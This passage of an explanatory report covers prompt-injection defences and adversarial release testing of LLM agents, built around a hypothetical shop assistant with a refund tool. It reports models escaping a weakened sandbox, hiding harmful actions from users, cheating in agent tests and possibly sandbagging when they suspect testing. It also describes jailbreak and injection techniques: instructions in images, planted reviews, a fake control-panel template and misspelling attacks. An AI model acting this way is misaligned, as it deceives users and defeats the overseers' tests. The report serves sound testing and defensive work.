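*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences need extra computing. *AgentSys* (2026), which also promotes its own system, found that CaMeL used more than twice as many tokens as Progent or DRIFT when the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Customers wait longer when two models have to answer, and Tallam and Miller point out that somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

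*INFUSE* (2026) tested adaptations of Progent and of CaMeL's central idea on agents that act through shell commands. Neither adaptation reduced attacks by an amount distinguishable from chance, and the Progent adaptation cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Only a model trained to resist injections did measurably better. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, but one plausible reason for the result is that a shell can do almost anything, so rules about which commands are safe are much harder to write than rules for a refund tool, which does one thing and takes arguments with clear meanings.

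Better models also make the benefit harder to measure. Trajectory Labs, testing for Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts with the programming agent's classifier switched on, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. With the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The test was therefore a poor measure of how much the classifier added. A firm that can afford both a resistant model and strict permissions should use both, since an attacker then has to get past each.

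### The objection from usefulness

Companies buy agents to handle tasks that nobody planned in detail, and critics of strict limits say the limits prevent agents from doing this. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a fixed plan can fail over something as ordinary as a missing software component. An agent looking for a bug can't know in advance which files it will have to open. They also think benchmarks hide the problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way.

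Foerster and colleagues' results suggest how much performance is lost on harder work. They took 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without restrictions and gave them to a version that had to plan everything before seeing the screen. It completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. They report the 57% as retained performance, which assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

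Xiang and colleagues still defend system-level limits, but they would let the agent revise its plan. A separate model would judge each proposed change from a short, structured description, without seeing the web pages or emails behind it, so an attacker would have much less room to influence the decision. If the request itself were ambiguous, the system would ask the user. This keeps more of the agent's flexibility but gives some security decisions back to a model and to people who may approve whatever they see.

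Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead propose building agents for particular jobs and accepting that they cannot do everything. This is convincing for the shop assistant, whose customers want refunds, order details and opinions about kettles. A refund tool that can pay only the original card takes away nothing they need. A programming agent is a harder case because running unforeseen commands is most of its job. Its users can keep it away from live customer data and passwords, but they still depend heavily on the model to resist attacks that could affect the code it is allowed to change.

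## How an adversarial test becomes a pass or fail decision

Strict permissions limit the damage a fooled model can do, but the firm that sells the shop assistant still has to decide whether attackers can fool it too often for it to be released. NIST's AI profile recommends testing but leaves the firm to choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark. These choices can by themselves determine whether the assistant passes, so the firm should make them before it runs the first attack.

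### From possible harm to attacker goals

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes every attack in terms of the system, the actor who causes the failure, the techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. It advises testers to start with the impact and work back to the ways someone could cause it. A team that starts from a list of known attacks is less likely to find problems that matter in practice.

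For the shop assistant, one impact is that the shop loses money through the refund tool. The model processes customers' chat messages, strangers' reviews and suppliers' product descriptions, so the firm has three routes to test.

Working backwards also shows which tests to leave out. Large models can often follow instructions in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A small model may not understand the encoding, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of effort to test one that way. Testing still needs to cover ordinary software flaws. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's testers found an outdated library that could let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a crafted file, without involving the model.

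Each goal then needs a definition of success precise enough that two people reading the same log would agree.

| Attacker's goal | Attacker | An attempt succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Get a refund paid to someone other than the customer | Author of a planted review | The test payment system records the payment |
| Trigger a refund the customer did not request | Author of a planted review | The payment system records a refund with no matching request |
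| Learn another customer's address | Logged-in customer | The reply contains an address belonging to someone else in the test database |
| Get malicious code | Logged-in customer | A security engineer judges that the code would work with little change |

The firm also has to decide how to score an attempt in which the model requests a forbidden refund and the refund tool blocks it. The attack succeeded against the model but harmed no one. It makes sense to record both the request and the block, and to base the release decision on the harm. If 12 of 600 planted reviews lead the model to request a forbidden refund and the tool blocks all 12 requests, the assistant may be fit to release, but the firm has learned how much it depends on the tool.

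Poor definitions can make the results meaningless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests that researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answered the other nine would have looked unsafe.

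### What people and automated tools find

Attackers can disguise a forbidden request as fiction or as a harmless task, hide instructions in a document or image, switch to another language, or spread a request over several messages. Programs can also search for strings that look like nonsense to a person but change how the model responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as these searches, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

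People are also good at combining weaknesses. In another Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote those injections by hand, with the whole system in mind.

Automated tools can keep attacking for much longer than people can. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site where people practise attacking language models. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with some automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. On one challenge, an automated attack failed 613 times before a slightly misspelled name got the protected data out of the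 model. On another, a person succeeded on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game.

The gap between 69.5% and 47.6% is weak evidence that automation is better for the same effort. Users chose their own method, and harder challenges gave them more reason to write a program. Mulla and colleagues also partly used language models to decide which sessions were automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human contestants range from beginners to experts, so their average may understate what a skilled attacker can do. It also notes that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one.

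People and automated tools miss different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that people often fail to find the unnatural strings that automated searches uncover. Automated tools do not readily find some human strategies, such as spreading an attack over several messages. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents its own automated attacker, a library of both human and machine attacks had a higher success rate than either kind alone. The firm could ask a few skilled people to find attacks that nearly work on the assistant, then have software try hundreds of variations.

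Three free tools can do much of the repetitive work:

- PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a kit for building attacks on a particular product. It supplies sets of prompts, converters that rewrite them, automated strategies for conversations with several turns, and scorers for the replies.
- garak, from Nvidia, is a scanner. It sends a model many examples of known types of attack and runs a detector on each reply.
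- Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs evaluations and logs the results. It comes with many public benchmarks, and a team can add its own tests and graders.

None of these tools knows that the shop forbids refunds after 30 days. The firm has to write that test itself.

### Fixing the version and the settings

A test result applies to one version of the assistant. Before the run, the firm records the model's version, its instructions, the tools it can call, the filters and the permissions, and keeps them unchanged until the run ends. It also records the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks among likely fragments of text. Testers should use the settings that customers will get.

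Testers also need fake customers, a copy of the database and a payment system that moves no money, and they should reset all of these between attempts so that one attack does not affect the next. Isolation matters more if the assistant can act for long periods without supervision. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article in the National Law Review, reports that in October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies recommended single-use infrastructure and minimal access for testing such agents.

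NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, guidance on running automated tests. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST dates the draft to January 30, 2026 and invites comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors.

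*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cited AI 800-2 as a draft in July. The network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The guide explicitly excludes red-teaming, but its advice on test procedure is still useful to a red team, particularly its distinction between how testers obtain outputs and how they score them. Scoring should always stay the same across the systems under comparison, while prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

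A release test has two aims, so it needs two parts. The firm can run a stored set of attacks unchanged on every version to see whether the assistant is getting worse. It can also let testers adapt their attacks freely to the new version, as real attackers will.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published rates often count something else. Many researchers give the attack several tries at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any try works. If each try independently has probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

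1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each goal and the older one had only one, so the two percentages are weak evidence of which method is better.

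They then asked an older model, Llama 2 7B, each of the 160 requests 50 times without disguising them, at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different grader.

The same difference appears among real users of Crucible, who succeeded in only 1.97% of individual attempts but eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. The firm should therefore report the number of goals, the number of attempts at each and the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The rate per attempt is useful for comparing versions, but the firm needs the rate over many attempts to estimate what a persistent attacker could do.

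### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the testers make *n* attempts and none succeeds. To find the highest true rate that fits the result, they ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became surprising. With the usual 95% confidence, that means solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If none of *n* attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is close to 3/*n* when that bound is small. After 300 attempts with no successes, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. If the limit is 0.5%, it needs 598 attempts with no successes. A single success considerably raises the number of attempts needed.

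| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no successes | Attempts needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Software can easily run a few hundred attempts that would be tedious for people, which is a practical reason to automate. Measuring low failure rates takes many more attempts, which quickly require a lot of computation even when automated, especially if each attempt is a long conversation.

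The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, but a test can break that assumption without anyone noticing. If the firm writes ten planted reviews and tries each 30 times, it has made 300 attempts but sampled only ten reviews. If none of the ten works, the result is still consistent with as many as 26% of all such reviews working. In AI 800-3, a statistical report from February 2026, NIST distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test items from its performance on the wider population those items represent. To estimate performance on the wider population, the firm learns much more from trying 300 different reviews once each than from trying ten reviews 30 times each.

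Real attackers also break the assumption, because they read the model's refusals, change what seems to have failed and share what works. The automated attack that succeeded on its 614th attempt had received error messages about its earlier attempts. An attacker like this can have much more than a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, even if the first try has only a 1% chance. Someone who keeps posting the same useless review will have a lower chance. The 3/*n* bound therefore applies to attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for different ones.

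### Errors by the grader

A person or a program has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. If the attempt was meant to trigger a refund, a few lines of code can check the test payment system's records and will rarely be wrong. If it was meant to produce malicious code or dangerous advice, firms often have another language model grade the attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, and less well in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they have turned to human experts.

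A grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and an assistant that falls for 1% of attacks. In 1,000 attempts, ten attacks succeed and the grader catches nine. Of the 990 that fail, it wrongly marks about 20 as successes. The observed rate is

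0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%

which is nearly three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%.

To use the formula, the firm must estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of attempts that people have graded carefully. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected results can become unstable when this set is small. If people grade 200 failed attacks and find that the model wrongly marked four as successes, the estimated specificity is 98%. But that result is also consistent with an actual false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected attack success rate would be 2.7% if the false alarm rate were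 0.5%, but below zero, which is impossible, if it were 5%.

When successes are rare, it is simpler for a person to read every attempt the grader marks as a success. In this example, that means reading about 29 of the 1,000 transcripts. This removes the false alarms but does not recover the attack the grader missed. To find out how often the grader misses attacks, the firm can mix transcripts of known successful attacks into its work and count how many it catches.

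Graders can also make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, its results show a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a real case in which graders often misjudged Claude 2.1's safe refusals of requests for harmful output, an error that was rare with other models. A new version of the shop assistant might therefore look more or less secure than the last one only because it refuses in a different style. The firm should recheck the grader against human judgments whenever the model changes.

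A model may also score well without doing the task as intended. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a write-up on how models can cheat in agent tests. This is another reason to grade what happened in the payment system and ignore the model's account of it.

### Choosing the criteria

The firm writes its pass criteria under PO.4 before the test. Four kinds of criteria are common, and a careless or hurried team can meet each one without making the assistant safer.

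Zero tolerance means that a single successful attack blocks the release. It suits severe outcomes that ordinary code can prevent, such as a refund to someone other than the customer. But firms that test less are more likely to pass. If 1% of attacks succeed against an assistant, it has a 61% chance of passing a test of 50 attempts and only a 5% chance of passing one of 300. The firm therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance, as well as the rule and the definition of a severe outcome. If the definition is left open, someone may reclassify a severe failure as moderate just before launch.

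The rule can be too strict when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader has 98% specificity, a perfectly secure assistant would get through 300 attempts without a false alarm only about once in 430 runs. A person must therefore confirm each attack the grader reports as successful before it blocks anything.

For less serious outcomes, or ones that depend on the model's judgment, the firm can set a maximum success rate based on the harm it is willing to accept. If it expects 200 attempts a month at triggering unrequested refunds, and each success costs $50 to put right, a 1% rate would cost about $100 a month. The criterion should apply to the upper bound on the rate rather than the observed rate. Otherwise a team could pass by making 20 attempts, seeing no successes and reporting 0%.

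Teams can lower the overall attack success rate by adding weak attacks to the test. Five successes in 100 strong attempts is a rate of 5%, but adding 400 weak attempts that all fail lowers it to 1%. Setting separate limits for each attacker goal and fixing the mix of attacks in advance both make this harder.

A third criterion is that the new version must do no worse than the last release. This is easy to explain and catches a change that suddenly weakens the assistant, but it also lets a poor assistant pass without improving. Small differences between versions are mostly noise. If the old version failed 6 of 300 attempts and the new one failed 9, the new one may be no worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 3,800 attempts on each version. Security could therefore decline slightly with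 every release and each version could still pass, unless the team also compared the new version with a fixed early one.

The stored attacks also become less informative as developers repair the assistant against them. In *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a FedScoop article, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says that models similarly "overfit" to widely distributed public benchmarks, so Scale AI kept the data for its new chemistry benchmark private. The firm could likewise keep some of its attacks from the developers and replace them from time to time.

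The fourth criterion weights each failure by severity and limits the total. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises accuracy measures for treating all failures as equal, and weighting corrects this. But it also lets a version with a serious failure pass if the team fixes enough minor ones. If a disclosed address counts 100 points, a rude reply counts 1, and the limit is 120, a version with one disclosed address and 40 rude replies scores 140 and fails. Once the team stops the rude replies, the score falls to 100 and the assistant ships, even though it still gives out a customer's address.

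A firm can apply zero tolerance to severe outcomes first and use weights or rates only for the rest. It should keep the no-regression rule as a warning that prompts more testing, because a few hundred attempts are rarely enough to show whether a small change is real.

### Triage, repair and another run

Suppose the firm sets a 0.5% limit on unrequested refunds and plans 598 attempts with different planted reviews. Five succeed, so the version fails. In triage, the testers check that the successes are real, repeat each attack to see how often it works, group attacks that share a cause and rate the harm. They find that four of the reviews imitated messages from the shop's staff and that the fifth was in Portuguese. At Microsoft, the red team stops here and leaves the repair to the product team.

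The developers could add a warning to the assistant's instructions, block the particular phrases or have the refund tool require a customer's click. Requiring a click would stop all five attacks and others like them, but it would add a step for customers. Blocking the phrases would be the quickest repair but would cover the fewest attacks. To check any of these repairs, testers need variations of the attacks that the developers have not seen.

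The firm then has to repeat the whole run, including ordinary refund requests, because the first 598 results came from a version that no longer exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models and warn that a repair may introduce new risks. Successful attacks from each round go into the regression suite.

Repeating a test until it passes makes a false pass more likely. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. If the team makes only trivial edits between runs, the chance of at least one clean run in ten is about 40%. The firm should allow a new run only after a change that could plausibly fix the failures, and it should review the results of all runs together.

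The test record needs to include every run, even those the team stopped early, because testers may have stopped them when the results began to look bad. PW.8 already covers recording test results. For an AI model, the record also needs the version and settings, the attacker goals and definitions of success, the number of different attacks and of tries at each, the grader's error rates, the criteria and the date the firm set them, and any exceptions.

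## How much a passed adversarial test shows

Suppose that after several repairs the shop assistant processes 598 new planted reviews without issuing an unrequested refund. That meets its 0.5% limit, but strangers will write different reviews, and some will try harder than the testers did. The firm can rely mainly on gates before release if a pass still predicts how the assistant will handle those reviews. Otherwise, the limits on the refund tool have to prevent most of the harm.

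### The same model under stronger attacks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment published in January 2025, when the agency was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting the attacks that came with the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time.

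CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. A firm that set its limit at, say, a 15% attack success rate would have passed the same model on the old attacks and failed it on the new ones. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the target system.

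The staff also repeated their attacks, because AgentDojo counts only one attempt at each. They chose five goals, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to downloading and running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

Public competitions have since tested many more models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks planted in outside data had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For the shop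 assistant, strangers' reviews would therefore be a bigger worry than customers' messages.

The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, the attacks triggered 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they triggered nearly all of them in most models. A gate that tests each behaviour only once could therefore pass a model that almost any persistent attacker would break.

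*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition with 13 newer models. The 464 participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

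Defences that developers add to a model have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

### Recent models

Some models now do much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures from a Gray Swan benchmark on which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table adds earlier results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. Only the last two rows come from the same benchmark, so the table does not reliably show how fast models have improved.

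| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals in AgentDojo | 57% | 80% within 25 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
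| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success in every row, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. This is probably because the model resists some attacks almost every time and gives way to others quickly. An average hides this difference, and CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately. The shop's firm would want to know whether the successful attacks produced a rude reply or a stolen refund.

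Models now differ greatly in how often attacks on them succeed. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attack success rates in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates cover 15 attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, and models that anyone can download generally did worse than closed ones.

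A few models can pass a demanding test that most fail. The firm still needs to know whether such a result would hold for its own product a few months later.

### Test sets go stale

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that models score so well on these tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. The tests contain attacks that worked on older models, and developers have had time to train against those attacks.

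The shop's firm will have the same problem with its regression suite. Suppose it collected its planted reviews while the assistant ran on a fairly weak model, then moved to a much stronger one. Nearly all the stored attacks will fail, so the new version will pass easily. Such a pass can mean very little. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from each model in their competition against the others, and none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. But participants had found 44 other attacks that did beat Opus 4.5, and the success rates of these attacks on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%.

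The firm should therefore have people attack the new model directly before relying on the old suite. If it can also get attacks from elsewhere, a few that beat a strong model are more useful than a larger number that beat a weak one. It should keep the old attacks too, because a later change could make one of them work again.

Gray Swan keeps the attacks current by running new rounds of the competition with new scenarios and new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. These changes make scores from different rounds hard to compare, because a falling attack success rate may mean that the models have improved or that the new scenarios are harder to attack.

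The result of even a fresh test depends on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues think that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. They also found one template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant had submitted all 63 versions of it. A firm that hired five testers might not get someone like that, and it could not tell from its attack success rate whether it had.

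### The deployed product differs from the tested one

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted programming environment, VentureBeat reports. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. A firm that read only the first result would have expected none to succeed.

Test results also depend on added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the success rate of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a programming agent from 7.03% to 2.09%. On Opus 4.6's graphical interface, they reduced the rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still far too high for an agent that can spend money.

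The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is the best result of its kind so far. If the scenarios were a fair sample of those that users will meet, the result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of them. It also applies only to Anthropic's own software, with its own safeguards. The shop's firm would use the same model without that software, and would write its own instructions, connect its own refund tool and choose its own filters.

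Instructions alone can change how well a model handles harmful requests. Opus 5 handled them better on claude.ai, where Anthropic includes safety instructions, than when testers reached the model directly and gave it none. Developers who build on the model get the weaker behavior unless they write good instructions themselves.

A test can also make a product look weaker than it is if the tested system differs from the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that its own products use. This is a reasonable way to measure the model, but evaluating a product requires testing it with its safeguards in place.

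An agent that passed an adversarial test can become vulnerable when it gets a new tool. CAISI's staff gave their agent access to a command line and tried to get it to download and run an untrusted program. They often succeeded. No attack could have done this before the agent had that access, so even a perfect score on an earlier test would not have measured the agent's resistance to it.

Gray Swan's latest competition, a three-week bug bounty that pays people for the flaws they report, addresses some of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the competition's targets as production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. The results should be more useful to people who buy complete agents, though the shop's firm will still have to test what it built.

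### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

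Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than its predecessors to suspect a test, which may account for some of the improvement. Measuring how much would require scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real work, and those get harder to build as models improve.

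OpenAI has the same problem. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi expects that later models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss some of this awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

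A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of dangerous abilities the most. If a model suspects a test, it might deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging, and so stay below a capability threshold it could reach. This is less of a concern for the firm behind the shop assistant, because its testers want to know whether a planted review works, and the model has no obvious reason to behave differently if it suspects a test.

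An adversarial test could still give a misleading result in either direction. A model might ignore a planted instruction because it looks like a test, or follow one because nothing real appears to be at stake. The template that worked in 21 of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios described the setting as a simulation and included a fake control panel. Nobody has separated the effect of the simulation story from that of the panel, but signs of a test may not always make a model more careful.

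The firm can at least avoid obvious clues that it is running a test, such as a customer called Test User 1 with an order for "sample product". Copies of ordinary orders and reviews, with the personal details replaced, would be more convincing. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a submission to NIST in which Apollo asked for better ways to handle evaluation awareness in agents. This suggests that more realistic test data will not be enough for the most capable models.

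### "Security theater"

Feffer and Sinha (2024) made a broader criticism before most of these results existed. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they surveyed recent exercises and the research literature to find out what companies and regulators meant by AI red-teaming. They concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but provide little protection. They still thought red-teaming might be valuable and that companies might be using it effectively in private, and they drew up a list of questions to guide future exercises.

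*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related argument from the history of red-teaming, which came from military war games and then cybersecurity. In those fields, red teams question a whole plan. In AI, they have concentrated on technical flaws in models, and this work is only a small part of the tools that organisations need. For the shop, a red team in the older sense might ask why a chat assistant should be able to issue refunds at all, a question that measuring attack success rates does not address.

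Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this scepticism in their account of Microsoft's red team. Their answer is to go beyond model benchmarks and imitate real attacks on complete systems, which is how they found an outdated library in a video product. This answers the complaint about scope fairly well, but only for teams with the time and access to work that way.

The other reply is that testing finds flaws that developers then fix. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, because human red-teaming could not keep up. It uses the results to repair weaknesses before wider release. When tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, OpenAI changed how they respond to high-risk requests. Zvi describes the problem as partly mitigated. Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the attacks that succeeded against that developer's models.

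Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different results. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, and the firm can act on it whatever else the test missed. A test in which no attack succeeds is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since the attacks may have been old or the testers unskilled. The criticism applies most to companies that advertise their passes but say little about how they tested, and least to those that publish their failures and what they did about them.

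### Test scores and real incidents

The most useful evidence would show whether products that do well in tests suffer fewer successful attacks after release. CAISI's experiment and the two Gray Swan competitions don't provide it, because all three took place in simulated environments and none followed products into use. Dziemian and colleagues warn readers not to treat their success rates as measures of security in real deployment.

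Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger posting a review would have to guess. But they were more restricted than real attackers in other ways, because they could plant text in only one place and it had to work within a single turn of the conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind. An attacker who can return to the same conversation and adapt might do better.

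A study of real products would be difficult. Companies would have to count how many outside documents their agents had read and how many attacks had worked, and they would miss attacks that the agent concealed from the user. Attackers also choose their targets, so a well-protected assistant at a bank could suffer more incidents than a weak one at a shop that attackers ignore. A fairer comparison would follow successive versions of one product and check whether those with better test results had fewer confirmed hijackings per million documents read.

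The existing evidence is indirect. Rankings of models seem moderately stable. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, Opus 4.5 again did best, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been last by a wide margin, did better than two others. The replay used attacks from the same competition, so it is only a limited check. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

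For now, the firm can reasonably use test results to choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing models this way, and the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to ignore. Passing a test is a much weaker reason to relax the refund tool's limits. If the firm raises the daily cap from $500 to $50,000 because no planted review worked, one review that its testers didn't think of could cost it a hundred times as much.

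Frontier developers can't always limit the damage in this way, because a model that helps someone attack a hospital may do all its harm in one conversation. They therefore need more demanding tests before release, including new attacks by skilled people on the version they intend to ship. Even after the model passes, they have good reason to start with a small group of users.

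## Who runs the tests, when they are repeated and who can block a release

Software companies keep changing their products after testing them, so they have to decide which changes need testing, who runs the tests and who can block a release. Microsoft has described its arrangements in some detail, and OpenAI has explained how an update with a serious fault got through its checks.

### Microsoft's release reviews

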